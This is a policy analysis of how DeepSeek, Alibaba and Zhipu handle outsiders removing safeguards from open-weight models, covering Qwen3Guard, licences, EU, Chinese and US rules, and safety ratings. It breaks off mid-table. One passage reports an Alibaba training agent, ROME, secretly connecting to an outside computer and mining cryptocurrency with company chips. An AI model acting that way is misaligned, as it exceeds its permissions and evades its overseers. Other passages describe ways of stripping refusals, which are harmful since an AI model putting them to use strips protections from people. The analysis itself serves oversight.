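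Anyone who downloads the weights and adds no protections should expect a result closer to the 40 percent. The test covers what the model does on its own initiative, so it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker, and a careful company could add filters that work as well as DeepSeek's. But the test is a good argument for separate approvals, because the same weights behaved very differently in the two settings.

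DeepSeek deserves credit for commissioning an independent assessment and letting the assessor publish an embarrassing result. However, if "0813" refers to a version from 13 August, the findings came more than three months later. DeepSeek could still use them to improve a model it hosts, but not to decide whether to publish weights that were already out.

### Who could retrain a model as large as V4?

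DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. It uses only about 49 billion at a time, so it takes less computation to run than its size suggests, but a computer still has to store them all. DeepSeek stores most of them in a four-bit format. At four bits each, 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, compared with about 19 gigabytes for the largest Gemma 4 model when compressed. Retraining takes even more memory, so few individuals could do it at home.

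However, modifying these models is easier than it looks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of every weight in the V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips, apparently by people outside DeepSeek. Other methods need less computing power because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, and they can be enough to change how a model responds to harmful requests.

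An attacker could also choose a smaller model. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, or about 140 gigabytes at four bits each, so a well-equipped workstation could hold it. DeepSeek says Flash, when allowed to reason at length, performs about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2, a leading closed model from late 2025. A later version, V4.1 Flash, scored higher than Mistral's Large 4 on an index of cyber skills.

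Attackers may not need to modify the released models much. In Mistral's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only about half of malicious cyber requests. Mistral competes with DeepSeek, but if the figure is roughly right, an attacker could often get help without changing the weights.

There is no reliable count of how many people modify DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM models. Upload figures exclude private copies and include many harmless changes, such as compression.

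### Why Alibaba's largest model is harder to modify

Alibaba protects the weights of its most capable models, such as Qwen 3.5 Max, and publishes the weights of weaker models, including some in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series. The Future of Life Institute lists the published models as "non-frontier" and found no tamper-resistant safeguards in them.

Google makes the same division between Gemini and Gemma. Keeping its best model closed lets Alibaba control the model and charge for access to it. Alibaba could have either motive or both. The motive matters because a company that holds back weights for commercial reasons may publish them when the market changes, while a company that does so for safety should have a test that the model must pass first.

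The division also shifts the question to the smaller models, because people can modify those. The institute found no published results on dangerous abilities for Qwen 3.5 Max. Even a full set of results for that model would leave a lot unknown about retrained copies of the open models, just as Google's Gemini results leave a lot unknown about retrained copies of Gemma.

The institute says Alibaba's approach to safety has two layers, one run by the team that builds Qwen and the other by Alibaba's security team. The second layer presumably protects Alibaba's own services. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME, with 30 billion weights, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's firewall caught it before the researchers did, which suggests how useful such a layer can be. Someone who runs an agent on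 their own computer has to supply their own firewall.

### How Alibaba's filter works

Alibaba's main contribution to safety after its models are downloaded is Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that check text for harmful content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, that cover up to 119 languages and dialects.

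The first version classifies a whole request or answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. It also identifies the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and whether an answer is a refusal. The "controversial" label covers content that some services would allow and others would not. A company can run the filter in a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

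The second version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. The steps are:

1. The user's request goes to the main model and the filter at the same time.
2. The filter labels the request, and the software running the service decides whether to stop the conversation.
3. If the conversation continues, the main model starts to write its answer in small pieces of text called tokens.
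4. The filter labels each token as it arrives. It flags the answer only if two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms.
5. The software decides what to do about a flagged answer, for example cutting it off.

In 86 percent of the 813 answers tested, the first token that this version flagged was in the sentence that human reviewers had picked out. It did worse when the main model reasoned at length before answering, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

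Because of steps 2 and 5, the filter can't restrict someone who has the weights. It only attaches labels, and whoever runs the model controls the software that acts on them.

A company that uses the filter will probably get results a little worse than the headline ones. The largest version of the whole-text filter averaged 90 out of 100 on English requests and about 84 on English answers, using a score that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. But for each test, the Qwen team used the result from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better, while a company has to choose a mode before it knows what its users will ask.

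### Can a filter make the model itself safer?

Zhao and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard to train safer behaviour into a model's weights, so that it would remain in downloaded copies. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small Qwen model, and tested it mostly on harmful prompts from a collection designed for studying jailbreaks. With thinking mode off, the original model answered safely 47.5 percent of the time, as judged by a larger Qwen model.

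Next they rewarded the model during training whenever Qwen3Guard judged its output safe. Its safety rate rose to 99.7 percent, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent, too high for the model to be useful. They then tried a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals. The safety rate was then 86.5 percent and the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent, with little change in the model's scores on mathematics, coding and science tests.

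In a separate experiment, they got almost the same safety rate, 85.7 percent, without changing the weights. Qwen3Guard monitored the original model's answers, and when it detected something unsafe, the software went back a short way and steered the model towards a better answer. This made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average.

The two methods seem about equally good for a company that hosts the model, but they differ greatly for a model that anyone can download. If a user leaves out the monitoring software, the safety rate immediately returns to 47.5 percent. If the safety is in the weights, the user has to retrain the model to remove it, which takes at least some effort. Developers that publish weights should therefore prefer training safety into the weights, or use both methods. The experiment doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need, because it covered only one small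 model and the Qwen team didn't report trying to undo the training.

Another weakness is that Alibaba has published "base" models, the equivalent of Google's "pre-trained" Gemma versions, as well as finished ones. For some purposes, a person who wants a Qwen model without refusals can download one that was never trained to refuse, although base models are harder to use. The Qwen team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base to collect many of the unsafe answers it needed to train the filter, because models with safety training rarely produced them.

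Zhao and colleagues call Qwen3Guard "not a complete solution". Their list of limitations covers users who disguise harmful requests, cultural bias in the training data, mistakes on unclear or unfamiliar text, and differences between countries' laws and customs. They don't list users who leave the filter out or retrain the main model. That omission is understandable in a paper about a filter, since every filter has this weakness, but for an open-weight developer it is the most important one.

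Users can also have good reasons to change a filter like this. Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which covers false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. A newspaper or a history department might not want to rely on a Chinese company's training data to decide what is false on these topics. Because the weights are open, it can turn off that category or train its own version, but someone with worse motives can do the same with the categories on weapons and abuse.

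### What Zhipu's staff recommend and what Zhipu has published

Zhipu staff helped write Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models, which addresses modification more directly than anything from the other developers. If Zhipu followed the framework's advice on testing models after hostile fine-tuning and published the results, it would be ahead of every other developer in this comparison.

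But a paper by some of a company's staff isn't a company policy. Zhipu pledged in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey it gave its status as "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". It said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable but hadn't published it because the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

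Its other answers help to explain how the company thinks about safety:

- **Staff:** Zhipu has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff. It described their work as immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and controlling safety online.
- **Outside testing:** it hadn't commissioned independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its most capable model.
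- **Version tested:** it released the same version of its flagship that it had used in its final round of safety tests.
- **Emergencies:** it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, tighten safeguards and restrict particular abilities. It has a written emergency plan, a named person in charge and a round-the-clock duty roster, and it had run at least one full drill in the past year.

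Zhipu gave more detail about emergencies than many companies would, and its precautions are serious ones for a hosted service. They don't help much with open weights, which Zhipu can't recall. Other companies also distribute GLM models, so Zhipu would have to ask NVIDIA, for example, to remove a faulty one from its catalogue.

### Did Zhipu test a model that it had retrained for harm?

The survey asked companies whether they had tested their current frontier model by training it to excel at potentially dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents or carrying out cyberattacks. A company could answer "none", "partial" for one or two areas of risk, or "comprehensive" for three or more. One company, apparently Zhipu, chose "partial" and selected deceptive alignment and autonomy, meaning whether a model might mislead people about its goals or act independently.

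If Zhipu itself gave the answer, it has done something few other companies have. OpenAI answered "none" for GPT-5.5, reasoning that testing a version without refusals is enough for a model whose weights it doesn't release. But it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, on biological and cyber tasks because outsiders could do the same.

By OpenAI's reasoning, Zhipu should also test those two areas because it publishes its flagship models. Deception and autonomy matter, but the most obvious danger from modified open weights is that someone will use them to get help with an attack, and Zhipu doesn't seem to have tested for this through fine-tuning. It also hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge the test it apparently did run. The institute found no details of safety evaluations in GLM-5's documentation, and it is unclear whether Zhipu's answer was about GLM-5 or the older GLM-4.6, which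 the survey listed as its frontier model.

### What Zhipu's technical reports measure

In *ChatGLM* (2024), its report on the GLM-4 generation, Zhipu said it checked its alignment data for safety, removed risky samples, and corrected harmful answers with the help of human reviewers. It also reported that GLM-4 did about as well as Claude 3 Opus on part of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test.

Zhipu used the same test, SafetyBench, a year later in *GLM-4.5* (2025). It has 11,435 questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 89.71. GLM-4.5 did best on physical health and needed the most improvement on unfairness and bias.

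The safety section of the GLM-4.5 report covers only SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, and doesn't mention retraining. SafetyBench is a poor guide to how a model will behave after someone modifies it, because it checks whether the model can pick the right answer, for example that a certain act is illegal. A model could pick that answer and still help a user commit the act. Removing a model's refusals might therefore barely change its score.

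Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) focuses on coding and long tasks. The model has 744 billion weights, more than twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Zhipu says it was the first open-weight model to score 50 on a widely used index of general ability. The institute notes that Zhipu reported GLM-5's score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, as an ability and not as part of a risk assessment. Mistral reports its cyber scores the same way.

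Its lead over other open models also weakens the marginal risk argument, because Zhipu couldn't say that people could already download a better model, at least for the abilities the index measures.

Zhipu also adapted GLM-5 to run on seven kinds of Chinese chip from the first day, including Huawei's. This helps Chinese companies that can't easily buy NVIDIA's hardware, and it lets more people run the model without Zhipu's safeguards.

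### How Zhipu released its latest models

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, after people had tried the model under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Anonymous trials mainly let developers get opinions that their brand hasn't influenced. They also let developers see how people use or misuse a model before they lose control of the weights.

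Zhipu has described a more gradual release for the successor to GLM-5.3, the larger model that Anthropic's researchers criticised. On 23 November, it opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers to its coding plan, according to a short report in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai, *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Zhipu said it would open the API after completing a safety assessment and planned to publish the weights responsibly. The report doesn't explain what "responsibly" means.

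This is the right order, since Zhipu can still withdraw the model while only subscribers have it. But subscribers got the model before the safety assessment was complete, so the assessment mainly protects against the risks of wider release. Outsiders would have more reason for confidence if Zhipu said whether the assessment includes fine-tuning for harm and what result would stop the company from publishing the weights. Zhipu has also announced that its next model will be significantly larger, which makes a clear rule more urgent.

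### What the licences leave the developers able to do

DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, and Zhipu used the same licence for GLM-5.3. It lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they include the copyright notice and the licence text, and it provides no warranty. Someone who strips the refusals from DeepSeek's V4 and sells access to the result complies with the licence if they include the notice and the licence text.

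Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under Apache 2.0, which is slightly more demanding because people who pass on modified files have to state that they changed them. This is a useful warning to a company choosing a model that the copy isn't the original, but people can comply without disclosing that they removed the safeguards.

Neither licence lets a developer end someone's rights because of what they do with a model. DeepSeek and Zhipu can't require a company hosting a modified model to keep filters in place, but Mistral could under its licence for Large 4. DeepSeek and Zhipu can complain if someone drops the required notice or misleadingly uses their name.

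Like the terms that Google and NVIDIA dropped, a stricter licence would mainly have helped against public copies. The developers would also have needed someone to receive complaints, and DeepSeek has been weak on this. When security researchers found one of its databases open to the public in 2025, they couldn't find a security contact, so they sent mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour but never replied to them. It now has a Transparency Center on its website, where it published the new policy.

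### The three developers against the four questions

In the table, "silent" means that the named documents don't address the question. The company may still have done the work privately.

| Question | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its published risk rules cover open-weight release? | Yes, since December 2026, with separate approval for weights | Silent: no published framework as of June 2026 | Silent: no published framework as of June 2026 |
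| Does it acknowledge that others can remove safeguards? | No safety section in the V4 report (2026) | Silent in the limitations listed for Qwen3Guard (2025) | Some staff do in a 2026 paper; silent in the safety section of the GLM-4.5 report (2025) |
| Has it published tests of a modified version? | Silent in V4's documents, as of June 2026 | Silent in the documents for Qwen 3.5 Max, a closed model, as of June 2026 | Apparently ran one in a single area; silent in GLM-5's documents, as of June 2026 |
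| What can it do after release? | Change its hosted service; the MIT licence sets no limits on use | Change its hosted service; Apache 2.0 sets no limits on the use of Qwen3Guard | Return its hosted models to an older version within 12 hours; the MIT licence sets no limits on use |

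## Do outside commitments or laws require these developers to consider modification?

Only the EU's rules explicitly require developers to consider modification. Of the six developers, only Google and Mistral have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which commits them to safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks. This commitment covers only their most powerful models, so it probably doesn't cover Gemma. Mistral and Zhipu seem to have broken a separate promise, made in Seoul in 2024, to publish a safety framework, but a company could keep that promise without considering how outsiders might modify its published weights.

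### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists Google, Mistral and Zhipu among them (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA and three smaller companies joined in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all 20 signatories as of December 2025, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is among them.

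Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the signatory would keep its models below them. A signatory that couldn't keep a model below the thresholds would not develop or deploy it. These promises are voluntary, and the text has no penalties.

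The companies didn't mention publishing weights or what other people might do to a released model. They promised to protect weights, but only "unreleased" ones. Their closest promise was to consider how well their mitigations reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse".

That phrase could cover a lot, including safeguard removal, which is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse. A developer that counts refusal training as a protection for published weights, without checking how easily it can be removed, hasn't really assessed how well the protection works.

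However, the commitments cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. This definition, like NVIDIA's, lets a developer release open-weight models slightly less capable than the most advanced ones, say nothing about modification and still claim to have kept its commitments.

Publishing no framework is harder to excuse. METR's December 2025 list included none from Mistral or Zhipu, and the Future of Life Institute still found none in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. The commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but applying that to not publishing at all is a stretch. Mistral might argue that it had no frontier model, but it knew what models it had when it made the promise.

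Google and NVIDIA did publish safety frameworks, but it is difficult to check whether they follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks, found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

### Which models face the EU's strictest rules?

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it covers companies based anywhere in the world. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company falls under the Act when it supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free, and offering the model for download counts as supplying it. NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu can therefore have duties under the Act although they haven't signed the code. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and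 the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

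Developers rarely publish this number, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token of text. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, so it would reach the threshold after about 54 trillion tokens:

6 × 31 billion × 54 trillion ≈ 10^25

That is a lot of text for a model of this size. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 49 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Later stages of training add to the total, so both models could be closer to the threshold than these figures suggest. Still, Gemma 4 may well fall below it. Google would then have no systemic-risk duties for Gemma unless the Commission designated the model, which it can do if a model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

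A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to prove this. DeepSeek could cite its own estimate that it trails the leaders. The Commission says the standard will rise as models improve, so a dangerous model could eventually stop qualifying as one of the most advanced, as it could under Google's definition of a frontier model.

The Commission doesn't let a developer escape the strict rules by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add, an argument that would matter for open weights. Refusal training may help a developer meet its duties, but it doesn't remove them.

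It is unclear how many open-weight developers will be in this group. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and wanted the Commission to focus on risks specific to the frontier. That focus would spare small companies a lot of work but could exclude capable open models that people can modify.

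### What the open-source exemption leaves out

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing some of the documentation it normally requires for regulators and for companies that build on a model. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the licence must also allow people to use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions. A developer that charges for commercial use loses the exemption, because this counts as making money from the model. Mistral would probably not qualify with Large 4, because companies need a commercial licence to offer it as a service. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek's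 V4 seem more likely to qualify because their licences are permissive.

The exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk, so a developer must still test such a model even if it publishes the weights. But the companies most likely to fine-tune a smaller open model may get less information about it because of the exemption.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

Someone who modifies a model usually doesn't take on its developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the Commission mainly expects them to document their changes.

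For a leading model, a third of the training cost would be tens of millions of dollars. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Safeguard removal falls far below it.

The high threshold makes sense for a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, since it would be unreasonable to regulate the firm like Google. But it also means these rules place no obligations on someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result. Other laws still apply if that person commits a crime.

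The original developer isn't clearly responsible for the stripped copy either. The Commission treats further work by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, but says that "different considerations apply" when someone else changes the model. The best time to address modification is therefore before release.

### What Google and Mistral agreed to in the EU code

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google and Mistral as signatories, but not NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

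The most relevant commitment is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which says safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Signatories must choose these safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

The second phrase more plausibly doesn't let developers do less for open weights. The drafters told signatories to interpret every promise in light of the goal of reducing systemic risk, and a fine-tuning attack is much easier when anyone can download the weights. A developer could still read the phrase more loosely, since developers can't monitor downloaded copies.

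Other parts of the chapter support this reading:

- **Identifying risks:** signatories treat release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of systemic risk.
- **Testing abilities:** their tests must draw out at least as much ability as the people likely to misuse the model could. The drafters name fine-tuning as one way to do this.
- **Testing safeguards:** the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including against fine-tuning attacks.
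- **Leaving a margin:** signatories allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, and for people getting around or switching off its safeguards.
- **Watching after release:** suggested methods include searching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Signatories must also make it easier for people who modify a model to report serious incidents.

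Suppose Mistral's Large 4 poses systemic risk, and Mistral considers it safe to publish because it refuses nearly all malicious cyber requests. Mistral would then have to find out how much of that refusal training survives deliberate fine-tuning. If little survives, it would need another reason to consider the release acceptable, such as evidence that a retrained copy wouldn't help attackers much. It isn't clear that any safeguard is "sufficiently robust" once an attacker has the weights.

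Mistral hasn't published a test like this, but it may still be following the code. Signatories give the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, their full framework and a report on each model. They must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The framework must be complete at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. So if Large 4 is covered, the AI Office should have a Mistral framework that the public hasn't seen.

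Some of Mistral's precautions also match the code, which lists initially withholding a model's weights as an example of a safeguard. Mistral did this with Large 4.

### Where the EU code is weaker on open weights

The code doesn't ban publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. A signatory may publish them if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria that it sets and must justify. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, it promises to take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but these steps won't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

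Signatories also promise to protect weights from theft only until they publish them. That limit is unavoidable, but the commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. One company's release of a powerful open-weight model can therefore end the duty to secure weaker models at every other company, including models their developers never meant to publish.

The drafters were more careful about comparing risks. A signatory can skip some of its testing if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full assessment that its developer sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A recent competing model with weak safeguards wouldn't qualify,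 whereas Google's framework lets staff compare a planned release with any publicly available model.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and order developers to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model.

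The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says that the office may use its other powers if these aren't sufficient.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, wouldn't name the companies. She told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that the main concern was to stop people or AI systems from stealing models. The Commission also asked how developers monitor the use of their models after release and how much access they give outside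 testers.

The question about theft has little relevance to published weights. The question about monitoring is much more awkward for an open-weight developer, which would have to describe indirect methods such as searching hosting sites for versions with their safeguards removed.

Publicity about enforcement of the EU's AI rules has mostly concerned closed models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign yet of a case about someone modifying an open model.

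### What China expects of its developers

China has two relevant documents, and neither has the force of the AI Act. The first is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025. It is guidance, so companies don't sign it and face no fines under it. It is separate from the similarly named framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab that DeepSeek cites in its new policy.

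One of its concerns is that many products share the same base model, and models built from it can inherit any flaw in that model. This gives developers of popular open-weight models a good reason to fix problems before release, but doing so doesn't stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards.

The second document is a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed in December 2024 through the country's AI Industry Alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, try to provoke harmful behaviour from their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do. A company could do all of this for its hosted service without testing a retrained copy of its weights.

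The Chinese commitments also set no deadline for publishing a framework, unlike the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore did not break a promise of that kind by having no framework in June 2026. Zhipu signed both sets of commitments, and its missing framework is a problem only under the Seoul ones.

### Do American rules reach modified models?

California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

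The law counts making a model available for others to modify as a form of deployment, so it still applies when a developer publishes the weights of a covered model. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change one. But the law doesn't require them to fine-tune a model for harm before releasing it, and its rules on protecting weights, like the Seoul commitments, concern unreleased weights.

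Few open-weight models are likely to reach the threshold. By the same rough estimate as before, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 340 trillion tokens of training text to reach it. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is even less likely to qualify as a large developer.

The law could still matter for Google, whose Gemini models have probably passed the threshold. Google has to follow the framework it publishes, so California could in principle act if Google published a dangerous model without judging that the benefits outweighed the risks. But Google worded that requirement so loosely that a violation would be hard to prove. Legal deadlines may have led companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and four other developers published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, though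 some still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Google and NVIDIA are among its six members, but the other four developers covered here are not. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that members had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

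Neither of those steps is specific to open weights. An auditor could ask NVIDIA whether it had tested a retrained copy of Nemotron, but the answer would be more useful with a standard to judge it against. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they could include such a test.

### Who has signed what

The table leaves out the EU's AI Act because it binds any of the six developers that supplies a covered model in the EU. It also leaves out China's government framework because companies don't sign it.

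| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Chinese industry commitments (2024) | California's SB 53 | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed; framework published | Signed | Not a signatory | Probably covered through Gemini | Joined |
| NVIDIA | Joined in 2025; framework published | Not signed | Not a signatory | Only with a model above 10^26 operations | Joined |
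| Mistral | Signed; no framework found as of June 2026 | Signed | Not a signatory | Only with a model above 10^26 operations | Not a member |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Only with a model above 10^26 operations | Not a member |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Only with a model above 10^26 operations | Not a member |
| Zhipu | Signed; no framework published as of June 2026 | Not signed | Signed | Only with a model above 10^26 operations | Not a member |

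## How have external raters judged these developers on modification?

The Future of Life Institute seems to be the only major rater that looks directly at whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, and it doesn't grade companies on this separately. In July 2026 it noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral publish models without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive changes to the weights. SaferAI and METR examine companies' safety frameworks, but of the six developers they cover only Google and NVIDIA, and neither rater has a criterion about publishing weights.

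### What does the fine-tuning indicator record?

The institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies in six domains, such as Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

Under the indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", staff record whether a company offers fine-tuning on its own platform and whether it has released weights. If it has released weights, they usually note whether the models have tamper-resistant safeguards. If a company publishes nothing on the subject, they assume the public can't fine-tune its models.

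The table compares the July 2026 entries with those that the Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025.

| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma open; no tamper-resistant safeguards | Gemma open; nothing about tamper-resistant safeguards |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards | Some Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models open; no tamper-resistant safeguards |
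| DeepSeek | R1 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards | V4 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.6 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards | GLM-5 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards |
| Mistral | Not rated | Large 3 open; no tamper-resistant safeguards |
| NVIDIA | Not rated | Not rated |

The finding predates the table, as the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (July 2025) included the same remark about an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4 Z1 32B.

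The change in Google's entry is not evidence that Gemma itself changed. The 2026 entry mentions the release of Gemma 4 but omits the earlier remark, although the maker of a removal tool says he stripped that model soon after its release. The institute also dropped the remark from its entry on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, while keeping it for older open models from Meta and xAI. Inconsistent editing is the most likely explanation. The omissions make Google and OpenAI look slightly better than companies in the same position.

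The 2026 entries cite little evidence. The DeepSeek V4 entry links to the download page for R1, an earlier model. The GLM-5 entry links to GLM-4.6, and the Mistral entry links to a Google search for "mistral large 3". The conclusions are probably still right, since these companies don't claim to have made their safeguards tamper-resistant. But the links don't suggest that anyone tried to remove the safeguards from the new models or looked closely at what came with those models.

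The institute is just as trusting about hosted fine-tuning. Citing Google's documentation, it says that customers can fine-tune several Gemini models and that "safety mitigations are in place". It admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Protections on such services have failed before, so having them in place doesn't show that they work.

### How much does the indicator affect the grades?

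The indicator is one of nine in the Current Harms domain and isn't scored separately. The others are four sets of safety benchmarks and indicators for watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use. Each reviewer decides how much weight each indicator deserves and gives a company a single grade for the whole domain. The institute averages these grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight, if any, a reviewer gave to modification.

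| Developer | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | C | C | C | 2.01 |
| Zhipu | C- | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | C- | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |
| NVIDIA | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

The domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so if reviewers weighted its nine indicators equally, this one would count for 1/54, or about 2 percent. If Mistral had earned an A (4 points) on it instead of an F (0 points), its overall score would have risen by about 0.07, from 0.33 to 0.40. It would still have come last, behind DeepSeek.

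Nothing the institute published suggests that any reviewer gave the indicator far more weight than that, though they could have. Its summary of the reviewers' comments on Current Harms covers benchmarks, real-world harms and military work. Neither the summary nor the institute's main recommendations to the five developers mention fine-tuning or open weights.

Of the five developers, only Google had published a safety framework by June 2026, which helps explain the Safety Frameworks grades. The other four could gain a little credit by signing outside commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek received an F, and its December policy came too late to affect that grade.

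### Why did Mistral come last?

Mistral did badly on the safety benchmarks, which the institute calls the clearest dividing line in Current Harms. The table gives the average results for the five developers' models.

| Model tested | Are the weights public? | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
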